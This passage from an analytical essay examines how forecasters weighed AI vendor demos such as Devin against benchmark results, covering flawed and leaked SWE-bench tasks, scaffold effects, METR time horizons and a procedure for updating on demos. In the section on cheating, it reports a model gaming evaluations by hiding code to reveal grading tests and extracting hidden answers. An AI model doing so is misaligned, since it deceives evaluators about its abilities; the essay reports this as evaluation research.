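| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

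The respondents were unlikely to underrate AI. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, most had five years' experience or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Hype should have distorted their forecasts if it distorts anyone's. Yet the median forecast was too high by more than a rounding error on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, and most respondents who gave a range for that benchmark included the actual result in it.

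The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by accident, because it combined an early group whose forecasts were far too low with a later group whose forecasts were too high. A forecaster who copied either group would have done much worse than the table suggests.

Forecasters' largest errors were on revenue and on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and both forecasts were too low. The organisers had told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had independently measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Many respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores.

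The revenue figure given to respondents was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same multiple of the correct figure is about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. The median forecast was about half of actual revenue, and people who believed the companies' marketing would presumably have predicted more.

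The OSWorld comparison is less reliable. Its maintainers keep changing the benchmark, and an update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks.

### Was o3's coding score the best of five tries?

Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified as the best score at the time because it was the best of five attempts. Their rule allowed only one attempt, since an engineer fixing a bug cannot see the hidden tests to choose among five patches. They accepted a best-of-128 score on RE-Bench, which is consistent because an agent there can measure its own results and pick the best without help.

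The objection would matter a great deal if it were right, because a system that solved 71.7% of problems at least once in five tries might solve as few as 22% on a single try, assuming its tries were independent and all the problems equally hard.

The objection is understandable but appears to be mistaken. In its safety report for o1, published two weeks before the o3 announcement, OpenAI explained that it gave a model five tries at each problem and reported the average success rate. The average left out empty patches unless every try produced one, which raised the score slightly. OpenAI probably scored o3 the same way. The version of o3 it released in April 2025 had a single-try success rate of 69.1%, and it would be very surprising for that to be so close to the earlier 71.7% if the earlier figure had been the best of five. Lifland himself seems to have accepted the number elsewhere, since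 *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, used about 72% as its starting point.

### Coding forecasts made after o3

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story of very fast AI progress with many checkable predictions. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. The best score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). That was a gain of 2.5 points from the starting score of 72%, compared with the predicted gain of 13.

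Two small groups on Metaculus also made forecasts for this benchmark. In February 2025, ten people in a community run by an AI safety group at Harvard gave a median forecast of 94.2% for the best score by the end of the year (Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025)). Even their lower quartile, 90.5%, was almost ten points too high. Eleven people answered Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), which opened in August 2024, and their median date was 2 August 2025. Metaculus judged that a system reached 75% on 12 June, before Claude Opus 4.1 existed, so it must have accepted an entry that the AI Futures Project did not count.

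| Forecast | When made | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on LessWrong | March 2024 | Even odds on 80%, original set, within six months | About 30% | About 50 points short of the target |
| Metaculus, 11 people | From August 2024 | 75% on Verified by 2 August 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 7 weeks too late |
| AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 88% on Verified at end of 2025 | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
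| Metaculus, 10 people | February 2025 | 94.2% on Verified at end of 2025 | 80.9% | 13 points too high |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |

All three forecasts made wholly or mostly after o3's announcement were too high. The announcement may have contributed to this by coming so long before the release. Among systems that outsiders could already use, or that had met AI Digest's rules, the best score rose fairly steadily, from 62% in December 2024 to 70% by May 2025 and 80.9% in November. If o3 is counted from the day of its announcement, the best score jumped 17 points within weeks, then rose only nine points over the next 11 months. Forecasters who expected more such jumps would have guessed too high.

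This could mean that the o3 announcement made the typical coding forecast in the AI Digest survey less accurate. People who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish. If their median was above 88%, it was off by more than seven points, and any median between 74% and 88% from people who had never heard of o3 would have been closer.

But forecasters also had other reasons to expect very high scores. Respondents told AI Digest that companies trained their models to do well on this benchmark, that its tasks suited the new reasoning models, and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the midpoint. Epoch AI's reviewer thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%. Cotra, who had not seen o3 when she answered, also overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. So without the announcement, the error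 would probably have been smaller but not zero.

Trust in demos can hardly explain why *AI 2027* overestimated how fast the benchmark would rise. The scenario described mid-2025 agents as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". The AI Futures Project graded that description as broadly accurate and thought coding agents might even have been slightly more reliable than expected.

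The AI Futures Project estimates that, across all its quantitative predictions, the world moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The estimate depends on how one combines the predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. Treating all 15 equally gives an average of 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation about four months late. METR's 80% time horizon grew almost exactly as fast as the forecasting model behind the scenario predicted, but only two-thirds as fast as in a graph that the AI Futures Project had published with an error. The project also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up AI research in early 2025, partly because of a surprising result from a METR trial.

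### The developer trial

For that trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025 and gave them 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each task. Most developers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Among the outside experts METR asked, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

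The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, but the experts' predictions are far outside that interval. After finishing the work, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Demos may have contributed to the experts' optimism, though earlier experiments had also found large speed-ups on small, self-contained programming tasks. The developers' error is harder to blame on vendors. They had just spent weeks using the tools on their own projects, which should have corrected any false impression left by a demo, yet they still misjudged whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down. The trial is therefore a good reason to be wary of a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding productivity.

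The experts badly misjudged the tools of early 2025, but a prediction of 38% less time could turn out to be reasonable for the tools of a year or two later. METR began a larger follow-up trial in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

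### Forecasters who expected too little

Many forecasters were far too cautious before anyone had seen a demo of a modern agent. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included questions about AI benchmarks in 2025. It later found that superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had given only a 9.3% chance to the progress AI made on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, while AI experts had given it 21.4%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the figures were 7.2% and 25%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google did so that July.

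The institute found a similar pattern in biology, where experts and superforecasters generally thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems until about 2030 or later. Tests suggested that o3 had done so by April 2025. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made the same kind of mistake when they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. Epoch AI judged that models had met the standard for a high rating by the end of 2025.

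If forecasts made without demos tend to be too low, anything that raises them will often improve them, even if it contains very little information. Demos could therefore improve forecasts by luck. That would be a poor reason to trust demos, because raising forecasts makes them worse when they are already about right or too high, as they were for SWE-bench Verified.

Some people made the opposite mistake with Devin and let doubts about one product become doubts about the whole technology. Commenting on Rozendal's post, software engineer James Sullivan called Devin overhyped and described it as existing capabilities in a new interface. Answer.AI's trial later supported the view that Devin was overhyped. But Sullivan also suspected that problems with reasoning, counting and precision would keep generative AI from being good at software engineering for a while longer. Devin's weaknesses were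 poor evidence for that claim, because it covered every future system as well.

A trader in the play-money prediction market *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Unassisted] in October 2024* went further and repeatedly bet that the best score would be below 15%, believing the published scores were fake. Someone else pointed out that the leaderboard had already passed that mark. Nothing in the exchange connects the trader's suspicion to Devin, but the mistake of dismissing measured scores along with hype shows that disbelief can mislead forecasters as much as credulity can.

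Cotra has also reported making a forecast that was too low. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. A month later, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Besides METR's estimate, she cited agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. METR has since run short of tasks long enough to test her new forecast, but its May estimate for Claude Mythos Preview suggests that she was right to raise it.

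The compiler was a vendor's own demo, and it probably helped an expert. It had advantages that Devin's Upwork video lacked. Anthropic published the compiler's code, so outsiders could test it, and Cotra considered the demo alongside an independent measurement that supported the same conclusion. She also noted that the tasks were very well specified and that the agents had not done them perfectly.

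### How much of the error came from demos

Devin's launch seems to have led one person to lose a bet, but one bet is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The launch also made Rozendal expect capable agents sooner, which turned out to be right. Mowshowitz repeated a false statistic about Devin but kept a cautious forecast, and Aschenbrenner's forecast hardly depended on Devin.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated progress on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, by about 13 points, even though Anthropic had shown Claude operating a computer in October 2024, shortly before the survey opened. If demos regularly inflated forecasts, respondents should have expected too much progress on the skills companies had been demonstrating. They did overestimate progress on SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI attributes those forecasts to earlier scores, companies' incentives and the usual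 shape of benchmark progress, and doesn't mention product videos.

Among vendor announcements, o3's had the clearest effect on forecasts. It cut forecasters' typical error on FrontierMath from about 30 points to 10, but it may have added a few points to their error on SWE-bench Verified. Both effects came from published numbers rather than demos. A better test of demos would show a launch video to a random half of a group of forecasters, give everyone the same benchmark scores, and compare the two halves' errors a year later. Nobody appears to have done this for AI agents.

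People who register forecasts are also unusual in that they look up benchmark scores, and many of them enjoy being skeptical. Devin's launch may have led the non-technical people Brown worried about to make worse decisions about hiring or what to study, but they left no forecasts to score.

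## How independent measurement goes wrong

People who accuse a vendor of overstating its system usually rely on an outside test, so their case depends on the quality of that test. Outside testers have less reason than vendors to exaggerate what a product can do, but they can still run too few tasks, grade answers wrongly or set the system up badly. These errors can make a system look worse or better than it is.

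### Small samples

Answer.AI's trial of Devin, with 3 successes in 20 tasks, left a lot of room for chance. Statisticians often express this uncertainty as a Wilson interval, which is the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. For n tasks with an observed success rate p, the 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

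The table applies the formula to the counts in Cognition's technical report and in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*.

| Result | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, SWE-bench | 79 of 570 | 13.9% | 11.3% to 16.9% |
| Answer.AI, all tasks | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5.2% to 36.0% |
| Answer.AI, leaving out inconclusive tasks | 3 of 17 | 17.6% | 6.2% to 41.0% |
| Answer.AI, counting inconclusive tasks as successes | 6 of 20 | 30% | 14.5% to 51.9% |
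| Answer.AI, changes to existing projects only | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43.4% |

Answer.AI's 15% result only weakly confirms the 13.9% rate, because a system with a quite different success rate could easily have produced the same count. A system with a 15% success rate would score exactly 3 out of 20 about 24% of the time, and one with an 8% rate would do so about 14% of the time. The result therefore favours 15% over 8% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.7.

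Even a much larger trial would not have made the two rates comparable, because the tasks were so different. Every SWE-bench problem asks for a change to an existing Python project. Only five of Answer.AI's tasks were changes to existing projects, while most of the others involved building something new, researching a question or reviewing code. Devin failed all five, but a system with a 13.9% success rate would do so 47% of the time, so those failures are almost no evidence about whether Cognition's score was right. Answer.AI also graded at least one task more leniently than SWE-bench, which gives no credit for code that is useful but not fully correct. One of the three successes was research on how to build a Discord bot, for which Devin supplied code that was not fully correct but that the staff found useful as a sketch.

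Answer.AI would have needed about 200 tasks to measure a 15% success rate to within five percentage points. At 20 tasks a month, that would have taken ten months. Benchmarks with automatic grading avoid this delay, but their tasks and tests can have faults that a person would notice.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

About 18 months after releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI concluded that many of its problems were still unfair. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited 138 of the 500 problems, which it chose because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

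- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the solution that the problem never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One problem describes a single bug in sympy, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

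These faults lower scores. They affect 82 problems (59.4% of 138), or about 16% of the whole set, so an agent that wrote a reasonable fix every time might score only about 84%.

OpenAI also found a problem that raises scores. The projects in SWE-bench are public, so companies may train their models on the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the problem description did not explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark's problems, over up to 15 turns each. OpenAI's own model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions, occasionally word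 for word. This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI's test did not measure how much that raised their scores.

Remembering the fixes could raise a model's score considerably. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97% on the same 500 problems, failing about 15. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers faulted, it must have passed at least 67 of those. It may have remembered the fixes. Or it may have been better than earlier models at guessing what a project's developers would want, and some of the 82 may be fairer than the reviewers thought. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

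The way OpenAI chose its sample also affected which faults it could find. Overly strict tests cause failures, so they were likely to be among the 138, but OpenAI would mostly have missed tests weak enough to pass wrong fixes, because those tests don't cause failures.

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Within months it audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. This time OpenAI did find weak tests. They were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according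 to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents and researcher.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. By then, the best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June.

OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, because it competes with the companies whose models it was discussing. But it criticised a benchmark it had built, admitted that its own model had memorised answers, and then retracted its own advice, all of which was unlikely to help its sales much. The audits also do little to defend Devin's launch, since Devin resolved only 23% of a sample of problems even when Cognition gave it the final tests.

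### Poor setup

An outside tester also has to decide how much help to give a model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A tester who is short of time or uses a plain scaffold may report a score well below what the model could achieve.

One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, published two sets of results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. One set used the Standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models. The other used a Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its maker designed for it.

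| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

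With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored higher and cost less than it did at maximum effort in the Standard scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had given a likely explanation in July, when the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the benchmark. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold did show the model a record of its past moves and short notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest entries. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with automatic summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

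ARC Prize had a good reason for using the plain scaffold: it wanted to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and it thinks a truly general system should manage with notes alone. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made a similar choice in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, testing every model in one scaffold that offers only a command line. Such tests rank models fairly under one set of conditions, but they can badly understate what a customer would get from the finished product.

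Another error comes from comparing scores obtained with different scaffolds. Many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the benchmark's unpublished games, as TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 7.8% came from the Standard scaffold, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was real and very large, but the comparison added another 37 points that came from changing the scaffold.

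METR has found much smaller effects in its own work. Its early study of 195 fairly easy agent tasks (METR, 2024) was probably the source of Aschenbrenner's figures for GPT-4. Most of the improvement came from OpenAI's training, which raised the success rate by 26 points in the same basic scaffold. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, but this gained only eight more points, which could have been chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so an evaluator who uses whatever scaffold is available can lose a lot of performance without noticing.

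Two years later, METR (2026) tested whether the companies' own coding products would do better than its plain scaffolds, and found that they did not. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Anthropic's Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 had a longer one in OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as much text to work with barely changed the result. One likely reason the products did no better is that companies design them for use with a person. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering further help, although there was no user.

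Preparation probably explains the difference from ARC-AGI-3. METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Even so, when METR moved to new testing software in 2026, o3's horizon on the old tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. A good evaluator's setup may therefore lower a model's score only slightly on coding tasks, while a scaffold that removes something the model relies on can wipe out most of its score.

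### Cheating and tasks that are too easy

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated. In one case it hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model in its ReAct scaffold, and the model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

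| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each treatment has a fault. Counting a cheating run as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

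The small number of long tasks would have made the estimate uncertain even without cheating. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Another 26 would take 8 to 16 hours. METR had timed people on only five of these 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest. Once a model passes nearly every task in the suite, the suite can hardly distinguish it from a better one. METR (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report.

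Revisions to the suite show how much the choice of tasks matters. When METR added, removed and corrected tasks in January 2026, its estimates for the same models changed. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The old error margins were wide enough to include most of the new estimates.

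Other features of METR's method probably make its horizons too long. The people it times are new to the projects and work more slowly than regular staff would, which inflates the length of the tasks that models complete. A researcher at METR also noted that companies can train models on any task that a program can grade. This makes it hard to write gradable tasks that don't overstate performance in ordinary work. METR's horizons could easily overstate what agents do in offices while understating what the best models could do with enough effort.

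### Delay and dependence on vendors

Answer.AI published its results ten months after Devin's launch. Most of that delay was due to lack of access, since Cognition did not open Devin to the general public until December 2024.

Answer.AI tested a later version of Devin than the one in the launch videos, so its results may overstate what the earlier version could do. But a reader who treats an old result as current will underestimate newer agents. METR estimated in January 2026 that agents' time horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023, which is a fivefold increase every ten months.

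Specialist evaluators are faster, though not always by much. METR runs each task six times, checks the runs for cheating and often has to restart some of them, which takes at least one or two weeks. It published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, less than a month after the model's release, but didn't publish one for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also released in November, until February 2026. Its estimate for o3 came out when the public got access to the model, four months after OpenAI announced it. METR also skips some models. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate.

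Evaluators can avoid much of the delay if a vendor gives them early access, but then they depend on the vendor. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. The test was not strictly independent, because OpenAI had some control over the reporting, and METR told readers not to treat it as robust formal oversight.

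The help that comes with access can also make a test more accurate. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting it up in Codex. But vendors may supply claims as well as tools. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's statements about the model's expected capabilities and training, so if those statements had been wrong, the assessment could have been wrong too. An evaluator with no help from the vendor avoids this risk but is more likely to set the model up badly, as ARC Prize's first results for Astra suggest.

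### Typical performance and the attainable maximum

A vendor chooses a demo's task, run and caption, so the demo tends to overstate the system's typical performance. Outside testers can err in either direction. Their scores can be too low because of overly strict tests, plain scaffolds or old versions of the system, or too high because of leaked answers, weak tests or unusually tidy tasks.

Outside tests more often underestimate than overestimate the most a system can do. A genuine success proves that the system can do the task, but a failure may only mean that it lacked a tool, a better prompt or a larger budget. Running more tasks in the same scaffold does not fix this, because every run has the same limitations. Tests overestimate capability mainly when the system has memorized the answers or when nobody detects that it cheated.

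Poor setup is not a convincing defence of Devin's launch claims. Cognition chose the prompt, the tools and the 45-minute limit for its own SWE-bench test, and Devin failed 491 of 570 problems. Answer.AI's staff knew Devin much less well and may have got less out of it than Cognition could have, but Devin would have failed 14 of their 20 tasks even if all three inconclusive ones had succeeded.

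## How a forecaster should weight a vendor demonstration

On launch day, a forecaster usually has a video, perhaps a score from the vendor, and a few older test results with their own flaws. How much weight the video should get depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

A demo can prove that a system is able to do something, but it is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. It provides almost no evidence of when the capability will be reliable or widely used, which also depends on prices, rival products and how many mistakes customers will tolerate.

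People often treat a single success as a sign of reliability. *Introducing Devin* quotes Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, who called Devin's demo the first of any agent that seemed to reach human level and work reliably. But in Cognition's own results at launch, Devin failed on 86% of SWE-bench issues.

Demos are an even poorer guide to adoption. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its launch post opened with an animation of the agent booking a trip on Expedia. The AI Futures Project judged in early 2026 that such agents had struggled to get widespread use. By contrast, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September 2025. Even good measurements of capability don't help much here. The AI Digest respondents, who forecast most benchmarks well, expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological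 advance as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported that about 0.6% did.

### A procedure for updating on a demo

1. Write down a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it. Nobody can score a forecast that agents "will be able to do software engineering". A forecast that some system will resolve at least 80% of SWE-bench issues by 12 September 2024 is easy to score.
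2. Forecast the answer from measured trends and base rates, leaving the demo out.
3. List what the vendor disclosed: the number of tries, who chose the task, what help people gave, what the run cost, and whether outsiders can inspect the result.
4. Estimate a likelihood ratio. How much more probable is it that the vendor would have this demo to show if the answer to the question is yes than if it is no?
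5. Multiply the odds from step 2 by that ratio.
6. Decide in advance which outside result would reverse the update, and by what date it should arrive.

Step 2 comes early because a vivid case tends to make forecasters neglect other evidence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a forecast based on the details of one case the inside view, and a forecast based on the record of similar cases the outside view. Kahneman's example was a team writing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight. A launch video strongly encourages forecasters to take the inside view.

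The outside view can fail too. Many AI Digest respondents expected the companies' revenue to keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew almost fivefold in 2025. Others didn't check the scale they were forecasting on and predicted RE-Bench scores above about 1.8, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest possible average.

The easiest mistake in step 4 is to estimate the ratio for the wrong claim. A demo may be 10 times as likely to come from a strong system as from a weak one, but the question is usually about some later event. Suppose that today's system is strong with probability a if the event will happen by the deadline, and with probability b if it won't. If r is the ratio for strong against weak, and the demo tells us about the event only through the system's strength, the ratio for the event is

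L = (ar + 1 − a) / (br + 1 − b).

With a = 60% and b = 40%, a likelihood ratio of 10 for the system being strong becomes 1.4 for the event. A ratio of 1.6, roughly the ratio for a demo picked as the best of 20 tries, becomes 1.1. Even proof that the system is strong could not raise L above a/b, which is 1.5 here. A demo is therefore much weaker evidence for a forecast with a date than for a claim about what the system can do now.

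Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and got a smaller error than either set alone. Combining helps most when the two sources make different mistakes. Cognition produced both its score and its videos by running the same system, so a forecaster who has used the score in step 2 should consider only what the videos add to it.

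### An 80% score by September 2024

In March 2024 a forecaster had two prominent SWE-bench scores, 1.96% from October 2023 and Devin's 13.86%. A straight line through them rises 2.38 percentage points a month and reaches 80% in July 2026.

But benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Such a curve is a straight line in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The two scores have log-odds of −3.91 and −1.83, a gain of 2.09 in five months, or 0.42 a month. A score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. At that rate, the remaining 3.21 would take 7.7 months, so the score would reach 80% in early November 2024.

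A third option is to assume growth by a constant percentage. One commentator in *Introducing Devin* wrote of Devin's score that "this is what exponential growth looks like". Taken literally, that claim implies a sevenfold rise every five months, which would bring the score to 80% in late July 2024 and to an impossible level above 100% in August.

| Form of the trend | Mid-June 2024 | Mid-September 2024 | Reaches 80% |
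|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | 45% | over 100% | late July 2024 |
| Constant growth in log-odds | 36% | 66% | early November 2024 |
| Straight line | 21% | 28% | July 2026 |

The two more plausible forms give dates 20 months apart. The other uncertainties have smaller effects, though some are still large. Moving Devin's score to either end of its 95% interval would shift the log-odds date to late September or late December 2024. Starting instead from the 4.80% that Claude 2 scored when told which files to edit would delay that date until May 2025.

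Much of the gain may also have come from the switch to an agent, which could happen only once. Claude 3 Opus scored 3.79% without an agent loop, which implies that models alone were gaining only 0.14 a month in log-odds. If Devin's score rose at that rate, it would reach 80% in March 2026.

A forecaster could not have chosen between these curves from any video or from the two scores. A curve with two adjustable numbers passes exactly through any two points, leaving no data to test it. One of the scores was also the vendor's own, and SWE-agent's similar score came too soon afterwards to show the shape of the trend.

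Suppose the forecaster gives constant percentage growth a weight of 5%, growth in log-odds 25%, and a straight line or something slower 70%. Suppose also that, allowing for errors in each form, the chances of reaching 80% by September are 50%, 15% and 0.5% respectively. The weighted probability is 6.6%. Unfair problems might also have kept every system below 80%. If the forecaster thinks there is about a 50% chance of that, the probability falls to 3.3%.

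The videos, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, raise the forecast only from 3.3% to 3.6%. A forecaster certain of the log-odds curve would have reached 7.5%, and one certain of the straight line would have reached 0.25%, a thirtyfold difference. The weights are guesses, and someone else could reasonably double the result. But to justify even odds, as in the LessWrong bet, this forecaster would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 29.

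For step 6, the forecaster can use the June column of the table as a test. A best score below 30% in mid-June would be a good reason to abandon both of the steeper curves. The best accepted score was only 29.38% at the end of the year, so it must have been below 30% in June. The forecaster would therefore have known three months before the deadline that 80% was almost unattainable.

Both projections for the end of 2024 were too high, but the straight line, at 37%, was closer than the log-odds curve, at 90%. On the easier Verified set, the first score above 80% came in November 2025, between the two projected dates.

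### Cursor's browser

Unlike Devin's launch videos, two of the best-known demos of 2026 came with the finished program, which outsiders could download and try to break.

| What the vendor disclosed | Devin's Upwork video | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | Nothing | Several runs, with revised instructions (disclosed later) | Results of earlier models on the same project |
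| Choice of task | Cognition chose and shortened it | Cursor chose it | Anthropic chose it |
| Human help | Unclear | Instructions, but no intervention during the main run | A researcher built the tests and the agents' working environment |
| Cost | Nothing | "Trillions of tokens", no price | Just under $20,000 |
| Open to inspection | A video | The code, with build instructions a few days later | The code and its full history |

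*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 14 January 2026) describes how Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Planning agents divided up the work, and other agents carried it out. The agents wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and that his post drew over six million views.

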